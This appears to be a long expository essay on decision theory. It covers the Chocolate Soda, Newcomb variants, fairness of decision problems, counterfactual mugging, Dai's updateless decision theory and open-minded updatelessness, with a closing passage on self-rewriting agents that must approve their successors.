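You are a subject in a clinical trial that randomly gives half its subjects a Chocolate Soda and the other half a Vanilla Soda. You don't know which one you drank. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000 when the trial is over. You then choose either chocolate or vanilla ice cream to eat, and vanilla earns you an extra $1,000. Each soda also gives its drinkers a strong desire for ice cream of the same flavour, but they cannot detect this desire by introspection. Among earlier subjects, 90 percent of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate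 Soda, and 90 percent of those who ate vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

Once you are looking at the ice creams, the EDT formula gives these values:

Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Now suppose you could bind yourself to a flavour before the soda arrives. The program ignores your commitments, so making one tells you nothing about which soda you will get:

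Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

A user of EDT would therefore pay up to $1,000 to bind themselves to vanilla, because they foresee that they will otherwise eat chocolate. After drinking the soda, they want chocolate, and if the 90 percent figures also held for people who buy their way out of a commitment, they would pay up to $799,000 to escape the one they had just bought. A causal reasoner, who fails on the problem that EDT passes, has no such trouble here, because vanilla is worth $1,000 more at both times, whichever soda they get.

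Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. The sample is tiny, but the answers are hard to explain with the two standard rules. Nozick suggested in 1993 that people mix evidential and causal value. In both problems, though, evidential value favors one option by $799,000 (with a 90 percent predictor) and causal value favors the other by $1,000. A mixture therefore leads to one box and chocolate if evidential value gets more than 1/800 of the weight, and to two boxes and vanilla if it gets less. Someone who always did what they would have bound themselves to do would choose one box and vanilla.

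The Soda is also a cleaner case against EDT than Newcomb's problem. Lewis charged EDT with recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem supports it, because FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box. In the Soda, by contrast, Yudkowsky's alternative recommends the same choice as CDT.

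### Whether EDT really leads to chocolate

Some evidential theorists would deny that their rule has this result. According to the "tickle defence", people who know their own desires already have the information that their act would give them. If you can feel the craving, you learn nothing more from eating the ice cream. Yudkowsky blocks this defence by making the desire undetectable. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that an adequate model of deliberation does let people break such correlations by introspection. But that would make EDT agree with CDT, so its users would take both of Newcomb's boxes and have the same regret as causal reasoners.

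Another doubt concerns the 90 percent figure. A reader of the LessWrong essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* points out that if all users of EDT eat chocolate, half of them will still have drunk each soda, so among them the choice is not evidence about the million. The essay's author, answering a similar objection, suggests that the soda might influence which style of reasoning a subject finds convincing. In that case the $900,000 figure holds, but only because the soda affects how subjects reason.

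*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* also defends EDT against the charge of inconsistency by distinguishing two cases. If every earlier subject had made a binding commitment and the 90 percent figures still held, committing to chocolate would be good news even before you drank the soda, so EDT would favor chocolate throughout. If only you can commit, the earlier subjects' record is no evidence about someone in your position. You then face a different game, and EDT is right to favor vanilla.

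The first case is hard to accept. The soda can't cause a commitment made before it is drunk, and the program assigns sodas at random, so a correlation between the commitment and the soda would have to be a coincidence. The second case leaves the calculation above intact and differs only on its significance. It assumes that eating vanilla because of an earlier commitment is a different choice from eating it on a last-minute decision, since the two give different evidence about which soda was drunk.

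### When it matters that you decided early

Yudkowsky calls a problem time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when they decided on it. Deciding early has no advantage on such a problem, so an agent who would pay to decide early has a faulty decision rule.

Nobody disputes that wanting another rule is sometimes a fault. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953, and Yudkowsky turns it into a game. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die and ends the game if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, five minutes later, he checks a switch. One setting pays $2,400 and the other gives a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon these people will pay a penny to switch to the gamble, and after a low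 roll they will pay another penny to switch back, even though only the switch's final setting affects the payoff.

Newcomb's problem and the Soda are harder to classify. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't time-invariant, because only an early decision causes the million to be there. An evidential theorist can say the same of the Soda, because deciding on vanilla is bad news only after the drink. Yudkowsky thinks we should accept both excuses or neither, and he rejects both because he counts only the outcomes.

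He supports this with an argument about agents who choose their own rules. Suppose that at 7 a.m. an agent favors act A for 9 a.m., and at 8 it favors act B, though it has learned nothing in between. Each act leads to its own outcome, no matter when the agent decides on it. If the agent considers the whole morning at 6, it will see which act leads to the better outcome, and it will want a rule that favors that act at both 7 and 8. If it cares only about what its rules get it, it won't matter to the agent that one decision would have been a cause, or evidence, and the other would not.

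However, the criterion is less neutral than it sounds. People who choose vanilla at the last minute receive $101,000 on average, because only a tenth of them drank the Chocolate Soda, while those who bound themselves to vanilla beforehand average $501,000. If we compare only these payoffs, the time of the decision matters a great deal. Yudkowsky's verdict requires us to hold each person's soda fixed while we imagine them deciding earlier or later, yet in Newcomb's problem he lets the contents of the box vary with the decision. His reason must be that the forecast depends on what you decide and the soda does not. That is plausible, but a causal theorist denies that the forecast depends on your decision in any way that should guide your choice.

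### A rule that anyone would want to replace

In the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligent being shows you box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you choose by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. The being reads your thoughts and objects to any weighing of consequences, so she will die even if you take A because you worked out that it would save her. A human parent may be unable to save her. A program that can edit itself could change its rule to "maximise expected utility, except that between 7 and 8 a.m. on July 3, 2109, if faced with two labelled boxes, take the alphabetically first one without calculating anything".

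Every rule that weighs consequences would lead its user to want this edit, so all such rules are reflectively inconsistent by the original definition. Yudkowsky doesn't think wanting the edit shows that the agent was irrational before. He would think worse of a rule whose user refused to change it when a child's life was at stake. He concludes that his criterion was too broad, and that wanting another rule counts against an agent only on fair problems.

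An agent can reliably do worse than others, and expect to, without having a faulty decision rule. In the smoking lesion case, smokers who know they have the lesion can expect to get cancer more often than people without it. They may wish they had been born without the lesion, but they have no reason to wish for a different decision rule.

Yudkowsky restricts himself to decision-determined problems, in which the payoffs depend on nothing about the agent except what they decide in the problem's own choices. The process that sets the payoffs may respond to a decision before the agent makes it, as Newcomb's predictor does, but it must treat everyone who makes the same decisions in the same way. The Alphabetical Box fails this condition because taking the same box for a different reason gives a different result. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also fails it, because his predictor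 leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose by tossing a coin.

The condition applies to the process and not just to the track record. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day. If only people with the first genotype have ever tried B, everyone on record who chose the same vaccine will have had the same result. People with the other genotype who know all this should still take B.

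A restriction of this kind makes sense because, in a decision-determined problem, you can get whatever another agent gets by deciding as they do. If the first option in the alphabet gives the best outcome, someone who weighs consequences can work that out and do as well as someone who alphabetises. If the person weighing consequences does worse, their decision is to blame. In the Alphabetical Box, no decision reached by weighing consequences would have helped.

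### Fair problems and the mind police

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar restriction when they claim that FDT does better than its rivals. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They concede that no rule does best in every problem, since a mind reader could always give a million dollars to users of some other rule.

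Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a "mind police" case in which a powerful being destroys every agent it judges to be using decision theory X. Whatever theory X is, its users would want to use a different one. If reflective consistency had to hold in every possible problem, only agents that valued their rule above their survival would achieve it. A workable test of reflective consistency therefore has to exclude some problems.

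In *Success-First Decision Theories*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) defends much the same exclusion by comparing decision theories to medicines whose effects we want to measure. If someone poisons every patient who receives a flu treatment, and nobody else, patients on a placebo will do better, but this doesn't show that the treatment fails to treat flu. Likewise, if a demon kills people for using CDT, their deaths are no evidence of how well CDT guides choices. Greene accepts Newcomb's problem as a proper test because the predictor rewards agents for the choice it expects them to make, whatever theory leads them to it.

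### Whether the restriction favors the theory

The case against CDT depends on including Newcomb's predictor, and excluding the mind police does not settle whether to include it. Yudkowsky describes a narrower class of action-determined problems, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. On these problems, no agent does better than a causal reasoner, who never wants another rule. A defender of CDT can call this the class of fair problems. It excludes the Alphabetical Box just as the wider class does, but it also excludes Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky admits that there is something just about holding people responsible only for what they have done.

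His own class, the decision-determined problems, also has an agent that no other agent can beat. He imagines an agent, Gloria, who works out what each decision would lead to for anyone who made it, and then makes the best one. She does at least as well as anyone else on every problem in the class, but only because he has defined her that way. The choice of class therefore largely determines which agent does best.

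In a 1999 defence of CDT, the philosopher James Joyce describes a two-boxer called Rachel who admits she wishes she were the type who refuses the extra $1,000. She insists that she wants the options such people have and does not endorse their choice. On this view, she is like the smoker who wishes they had no lesion. Yudkowsky replies that the type Rachel envies is defined only by the choice its members make. This distinguishes the type from the lesion, but Rachel can still say that by the time she chooses, her type is as much a part of her circumstances as a lesion would be.

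Greene traces the disagreement to what we are testing. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it cannot affect, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If we vary the decision theory, starting from when the agent could first adopt it, theories that recommend taking one box do better. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between such tests when they say FDT gets the most utility. A fairness condition can't decide between the tests, because it only determines which problems to use.

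Yudkowsky has two better arguments for the wider class. One is that it contains the narrower one, so Gloria loses nothing on the problems where causal reasoners do best. The other is that people do respond to predictions of what we will do. In a case he takes from Parfit, your car breaks down in the desert and you can't lie convincingly. A selfish driver would have to spend $20 to rescue you, and will do it only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you get home. If you never do what will be worse for you, you won't pay once you are safe. The driver has no opinion about rationality and just wants the $100, but he can see that you won't pay, so he leaves you there.

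The driver also doesn't have to be a very good judge of character. If a Newcomb predictor is right only 50.01 percent of the time, Gloria values one box at $500,100 and two boxes at $500,900. She takes both, as a causal reasoner would, but she calculates the advantage as $800 rather than $1,000. When the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much money to invest, an error of that kind can change what the agent does.

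This is a strong reason to care about predictions, but it creates a problem for the restriction. Yudkowsky concedes that a real-life version of the desert case would not be decision-determined. Some people may blush more readily depending on how they reason, and others sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. The driver's response therefore depends partly on how people think, so Gloria's method does not strictly apply. If we admit predictors because real life contains them, it is hard to justify admitting only those who respond only to decisions. *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly points out that an engineer who expected someone to punish users of FDT would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

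The boundary is also unclear in places. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that a predictor goes by nationality. Such a predictor could be right more often than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning, and MacAskill thinks FDT would then favor two boxes. Many possible predictors fall between this one and one that simulates you, each with a partial understanding of you, and MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should flip somewhere in that range. Greene sets aside predictions made before the agent was born because he thinks they test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's decision theory, while Yudkowsky's definition includes them. So people who agree about the mind police can still disagree about which versions of Newcomb's problem are a proper test.

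Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge having no precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, yet the FDT agent always loses, while others may win. They suggest that a fair comparison would have a causal reasoner play against a copy of himself, but they know of no general way to find the matching game. They also say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Without a definition of fairness, their failure to find one is weaker evidence for FDT than it seems, because someone who trusts FDT may be inclined to see any problem it loses as unfair.

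MacAskill's main counterexample meets their standard of fairness. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right, and wrote you a note saying so. You will never meet another predictor. FDT favors Left, because people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks that any decision theory should recommend the act that brings the most utility when you are certain what each act will bring, and that FDT violates this principle here.

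Before the forecast, though, even a causal reasoner would bind themselves to Left, unless they would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning. So no rule can recommend both the act its user would have bound themselves to and the act they know will turn out best in this problem. Yudkowsky's 2010 argument leaves room for either choice, because he claims to have shown only that causal reasoners are reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones. He leaves the reader to judge what that implies about the rationality of causal reasoners.

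## Counterfactual mugging: choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem can hope that the box contains a million dollars. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) devised a case where you can no longer gain anything when you choose. Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

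If you had thought about the game before the toss, you would have compared two policies:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

But the coin has landed, so paying now costs $100 and gets you nothing. The conflict doesn't require a fair coin. If h is the probability of heads before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $10,000h − $100(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. Someone who gave heads only a 2 percent chance would still have valued the policy at $102.

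Nesov rules out two easy ways around the problem. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you can't commit yourself beforehand by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that even if physics contains many branching worlds, it lands the same way in nearly all of them. You therefore can't count on another version of you collecting the $10,000.

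According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent using either CDT or EDT refuses to pay. Paying causes nothing good, and once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence of anything good either. Yet before the toss and the prediction, the same agent would have bound itself to pay if it could. Both rules are therefore reflectively inconsistent by Yudkowsky's original definition. In this case, the agent changes its mind only because it learns how the coin landed.

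A reader of Nesov's post offered an everyday parallel. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Bob would like his $100 back. Several readers felt that you owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you want to keep Bob's friendship and have him do such favours again. Bob also didn't make your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. The sense of debt may come from these features, which Omega's game lacks.

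A symmetric version of the game is better evidence for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. People who would pay on either result always gain $9,900, while people who would refuse on either gain nothing. In Nesov's original, payers come out ahead only on average, and are $100 poorer than refusers when the coin lands tails. Still, once you see the coin in the symmetric game, paying doesn't affect whether you get the $10,000, because that depends on what you would have done on the other result.

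### Where the two calculations part

An agent can use its evidence first and then choose an act, or choose a policy first and then look up what the policy prescribes for its evidence. Write w for a way the world might be, o for an observation, a for an act and π for a policy. The two procedures are:

After updating: choose the a with the highest Σ P(w | o) · U(a, w)

From the prior: choose the π with the highest Σ P(w) · U(π, w), then do π(o)

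Both sums run over all values of w. U(π, w) is the utility of the outcome in w for an agent with policy π, where the outcome includes any predictor's response to that policy.

In most problems, your payoff in w depends only on what your policy prescribes for the observation you actually make in w. You can then group the worlds by observation and rewrite the second sum:

Σ P(w) · U(π, w) = Σ P(o) · [Σ P(w | o) · U(π(o), w)]

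The outer sum on the right runs over observations. Each bracket contains only one of the policy's prescriptions, so you can maximise the brackets separately, and each bracket is the same sum you would face after updating. This is why the traveller with the umbrella did equally well with either method. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails, so you can't maximise the brackets separately. An agent that updates on tails leaves the $10,000 out of its calculation because P(heads | tails) is zero.

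An agent that chooses from the prior still knows that the coin landed tails. If you offered it an ordinary bet on the coin, with no predictor involved, it would bet on tails at any odds. It uses what it has seen to look up the action its policy prescribes, but not to decide which outcomes matter.

### Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned this into a design for a program. The program has access to its own source code, S, receives an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that runs S, or logically equivalent code, on X would receive Y. A predictor's model of the agent could be one of these. Dai treats the physical universe as a large program that runs S somewhere inside it, so the same question covers physical consequences.

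Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), the rule of acting on the policy that looks best from the prior, without first conditioning on what one has observed. The original version didn't yet compare whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it exactly:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is a complete account of how every program the agent cares about might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

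In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. With Nesov's labels for the coin, an agent that pays ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way, so paying is better by $4,950 on average, as before. Dai's agent never sets the probability of heads to zero, even when its input is "tails", because its output for that input affects how much it receives on heads.

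Dai's other example shows that such an agent can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent must give a probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic score rewards accuracy. The agent gets the best average score over all possible orders of the balls by always answering with the proportion of red balls remaining. Its answer is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Ordinary updating gives the same answers, and the agent reaches them by choosing the response to each history of draws that scores best overall.

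The fixed weights are open to a philosophical objection. Dai lets a program's preferences determine how much each possible world counts, so the 0.5 on heads can be read as how much the program cares about what happens in the heads world. Someone who knows that the coin landed tails, and who cares only about what really happens, can reject that weight without being wrong about the coin.

Dai later found a fault in the original version. Suppose Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy picks A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same. Copy 1 asks what its picking A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also picks A, then by symmetry picking B implies that copy 2 picks B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 picks B, then by symmetry both options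 are worth $10. Either way, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one option, so it might as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

The revised version, UDT1.1, scores whole policies. In McAllister's notation, f is a policy:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the best f before considering its input, and then returns f(X). Two of the four policies here earn $10: "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2". Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in favor of the same policy. Each copy then looks up its own number in that policy, so one picks A and the other picks B.

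Giving the agent an M on which copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B would fix the original version, but then whoever supplied M has already solved the problem. The revision works because the copies share their code and preferences, and it doesn't explain how agents with different aims should coordinate.

Dai left two large gaps in the theory. Nobody knew how to calculate M, which requires probabilities for mathematical facts about what programs would do, or how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. Dai also considered a program that answers each input with whatever its creator would have entered for it in an ideal table of responses, so a designer's reasoning leads to much the same decision rule. By 2023, many problems were still open, and Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track.

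### A million dollars in plain view

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes produces the same conflict without a coin. In Drescher's version, the forecast concerns only what you would do on seeing the larger box full. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, two of the four policies compare as follows:

Take only the larger box if it is full, and both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

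Take both boxes whatever you see: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A user of UDT who sees the million therefore takes only that box and leaves the $1,000. If the larger box is empty, they take both, because this predictor doesn't consider what they would do in that case. A stricter predictor might fill the larger box only for people who would take it alone whether they saw it full or empty. Against that predictor, the best policy includes taking only the larger box even when it is empty, and one user in a hundred gets nothing.

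Drescher argues that you should leave the $1,000 because, if you took both boxes, the larger one would be empty. Your earlier state would have led to taking both, and the predictor would have seen this. The box is in fact full, and its contents can't change, but Drescher thinks this is no more of an obstacle than the fixed past was in the example of the raised hand. He grants that the conclusion is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk, and adds that people who reject it would never have seen the million.

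He also extends the argument to cooperation. Your decision whether to help one person may mirror someone else's decision whether to help you. You may know that the other person has already helped you, much as you know that the box is full. Drescher thinks it can still make sense to help for the sake of what you have already received.

Schwarz doubts the conditional on which all this rests. Suppose the larger box is empty, and the predictor has made mistakes before. In ordinary English, we would naturally say that if you took that box alone, you would get an empty box. Schwarz allows that with a very reliable predictor there is also a "backtracking" reading, which the philosopher Terry Horgan pointed out, on which you would get a million. But he thinks defenders of FDT should ask what would happen if FDT recommended the act, instead of what would happen if you performed it.

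Anyone who defends leaving the $1,000 behind has to judge the act partly by what the same recommendation would have led to in circumstances they know they are not in.

Drescher's argument also gives less reason to pay Omega than it first appears. Taking both boxes is incompatible with seeing that a perfect predictor has filled the box, but refusing Omega is compatible with everything you see, because the coin would have landed tails whatever you were going to do. Someone could therefore accept Drescher's conditional and leave the $1,000, yet refuse to give Omega $100. To pay Omega, they must also give weight to an outcome that none of their choices would have brought about.

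### Whether a good plan must be carried out

One argument for paying appeals to consistency between planning and acting. If paying was part of the best plan, it seems a rational agent should be able to carry out that plan. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), tests a similar principle, that a plan which is rational to choose is also rational to carry out at each step. He assumes that the agent's preferences are stable and that the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between steps.

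His test case develops Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. You first face a version of Newcomb's problem in which the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take one box. Before anyone opens the box, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* sets out the combined payoffs:

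| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If you are almost certain that the predictor is right and you make the choices one at a time, you will bet that she was right when the bet comes. Knowing this, and expecting that she foresaw one box, you should take one box, since that gets you $125 and taking two would get you $25. But compared as whole plans, taking two boxes and betting that she was wrong pays $50 more than taking one box and betting that she was right, whichever choice she foresaw. For every plan that includes betting that she was right, another plan pays $50 more whatever she foresaw.

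Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin to choose the boxes, so that the causal planner has a plan to settle on. The predictor can foresee that you will toss the coin but not how it will land. CDT then supports only the plan of tossing the coin and betting that the predictor was wrong, for an expected $75. But when you face the choices separately, the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers supports taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, for $125. So the principle fails, and in this case you shouldn't bind yourself even if you can.

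Schwarz explains this by what you control. If you hold the contents of the box fixed, the plan with the coin does at least as well as the separate choices. Both yield $125 if the box is full, but if it is empty, the plan gains $25 while the separate choices lose $75. However, someone who controls both choices at once can't rationally intend to take one box, which makes the box less likely to be full. Someone who chooses in two steps must treat the later choice like another person's act. Two prisoners would both gain by staying silent, but neither controls the other, and Schwarz thinks the same is true of your present and future selves.

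This case shows a problem with CDT more than a problem with choosing from the prior. An agent that lets the forecast vary with its policy, as a user of UDT does, scores the four plans in the table at $125, $75, $25 and −$25 if the predictor is perfect. It chooses the first plan and still wants to make the same bet when the time comes. The causal reasoner plans one action and later prefers another because CDT holds the forecast fixed while comparing plans.

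In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow describes a case that is harder for CDT. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the next one and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. If x is the probability that you keep your box, the expected value in dollars is 100x − 100 for keeping it and 100x − 60 for swapping. Swapping is therefore $40 better by the causal calculation, whatever x is. But you will then have paid $60 to end up with an empty box that you could have chosen at the start. Schwarz replies that the right initial response is indecision or a random choice, and that learning the outcome counts as new information, which his principles exclude. He concedes that the case is still worrying.

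The coin's landing is the sort of news that Schwarz's principle excludes, so one could accept the principle and still refuse to pay Omega. Omega's victim also never made a plan. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can act against its present preferences. Some of them rely on the rationality of not reconsidering a decision, so they don't apply to the victim, who never made one. Others rely on the benefits of a procedure for deliberating, and those could apply.

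### Which prior should bind the agent

The figure of $4,950 depends on a probability of 0.5 that the agent no longer assigns. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces this probability to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. But an agent that refuses to update on how the coin landed needs a reason to update on the rest of what Omega tells it.

A reader of Nesov's post illustrated this problem with No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose that before meeting either, an agent expects to meet Omega with probability a and No-mega with probability b. A policy of paying is worth $4,950a and one of refusing is worth $10,000b, so paying is better only if a is more than about 2.02 times b. Only an agent that updates on having met Omega can ignore No-mega. Another reader answered that a third being might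 reward the opposite behaviour and cancel No-mega out. That may be so, but the decision then depends on the agent's guesses about beings it has never met.

Demski (2024) argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that the usual claim about UDT and counterfactual mugging tacitly assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes. Your prior might, for example, give a one-in-a-million chance to being born in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with a policy of updating in the ordinary way. If that reward were more than about $4.95 billion, it would outweigh the value of paying Omega. You would then refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even though you know you will never meet the lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior will contain many such possibilities.

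Demski also imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. The calculation is the same each week, so an agent using UDT pays forever. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 because of a result that never happened. If Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin, the alternative was never possible, and Demski expects more readers to lose patience.

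As a remedy, Demski suggests updating the prior after a delay. At any time, the agent chooses its policy using a prior that includes its older observations but not its most recent ones, and every observation is eventually included. Such an agent could still pay when Omega uses a new coin each time, but it would eventually stop paying on the old coin. Demski offers this to show the conflict between UDT and learning, and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

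The obvious objection to updating is that an agent that does it at all will foresee losses and want to rewrite itself to stop. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an agent using UDT would not want to rewrite itself too. If its prior is poor and it can see this, it may want a better one. The agent expects, by its own prior, to do worse if it updates, but that expectation matters only as much as the prior deserves trust.

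An agent can be wrong about an ordinary fact without running into this trouble. Suppose you had been 99.5 percent sure that Omega's coin had two tails. Your policy can still include paying if you learn that the coin was fair and landed tails, because that instruction is worth $4,950 on average if the coin is fair. A policy can cover any possibility the agent thought of, however unlikely it seemed, but it can't cover in the same way a possibility the agent never thought of, or correct the weights the agent used to compare policies.

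Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent who chose her policy without thinking of a relevant possibility. Alice plays Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver predicts Alice's policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. An ordinary predictor will swerve if he foresees that Alice will always dare, so she adopts the policy of always daring. Then the predictor dares, and Alice thinks for the first time that he might be a crazy driver who dares no matter what.

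Alice keeps to her policy and risks a crash if she is closed-minded. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had, given everything she can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best by that prior. If the revised prior gives a crazy driver probability c, always daring is worth −10c and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. For example, if she considers the two types of driver equally likely, always daring is worth −5, so she should swerve.

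An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of the crazy driver, he dares on purpose. She then gets −1, although he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the revised prior, which seems right when the alternative is to crash to keep to a plan made in ignorance. They worry that early AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, while there is still much they haven't thought of.

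Alice could have tried to avoid the problem by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". According to a reply in a discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, this might have made her commitments more cautious, but she would still have had to decide what to do once the specific possibility occurred to her.

There is also no agreed way to find the prior she should have had. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. It doesn't determine how much probability to give the new one, and Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who argue that a new possibility can also change how the old ones compare. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even slightly less than full confidence in its prior may replace it with a different one when it thinks of something new. If Alice can replace her prior as well as extend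 it, then "the policy she would have chosen at the start" could mean more than one policy until she decides which prior to start from.

Demski reaches a similar conclusion by asking which prior we should give an AI system that follows UDT. The natural choice is our own prior, but we don't know exactly what it is. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and a policy that compromised between them would be disastrous according to the correct one. We would want the system to update by finding out which candidate was correct and then using it. Demski concludes that there must be some line between the facts an agent should update on and those it shouldn't, but doesn't know where to draw it.

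### Updatelessness as a commitment

Schmied's commitment theory explains one-boxing as loyalty to one's past self. It also accounts for paying Omega, without calling it the rational act. Schmied invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied thinks this gives the same practical advice as FDT without strange claims about changing the past, and that the technical work on UDT is best understood as an attempt to work out what the commitment requires.

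The question of which prior to use therefore becomes a question of which past self you should be loyal to. The timing of the commitment is also a problem. If you make it because of the good it will cause, it gives you a reason to pay when the toss and the prediction come later, but not when Omega's deterministic coin was always bound to land tails, since heads was then never possible for your past self. Schmied replies that the commitment should be fully updateless, so that you judge each case as if the coin were still unknown. Schmied thinks people can ignore predictions made before the commitment because nobody has been predicting people's behavior closely enough, but a program can't safely ignore them if someone else has its old code.

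Dai objected that Schmied gives up too much. In Dai's view, we shouldn't settle for a theory that tells us to force our future selves to be irrational if there is one on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two parts, one about choosing and one about keeping commitments, and that the proposal is a way to begin a conversation with sceptics. Schmied doesn't consider the proposal final either. The sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* starts with commitment theory, then argues that the full view needs claims about what exists and that those claims are true.

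A reader of Schmied argued the opposite, that the best decision procedure to have doesn't always produce the rational act. He compared this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and following the rules with the best consequences overall. This is Parfit's view of the man who takes the drug, applied to Omega. The view is consistent, but someone who holds it will hand over the $100 while believing they have most reason to keep it. At that moment, unlike a user of UDT, they would be glad to be released from their commitment.

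## A self-rewriting agent that must trust its successor

When the causal reasoner rewrote itself before facing Newcomb's problem, it could work out exactly what its new code would do. But an agent that repeatedly replaces its code with a more capable version will often have to judge a successor whose choices it can't predict.

An agent can approve of what it is in a weak or a strong sense. The weak sense is self-approval, where the agent can approve a successor like itself. An agent that doesn't wish for a different decision rule should at least be able to do this. The strong sense is reflective stability. A feature of an agent, such as its goal or decision rule, is reflectively stable if agents that have it will approve only successors that have it too.

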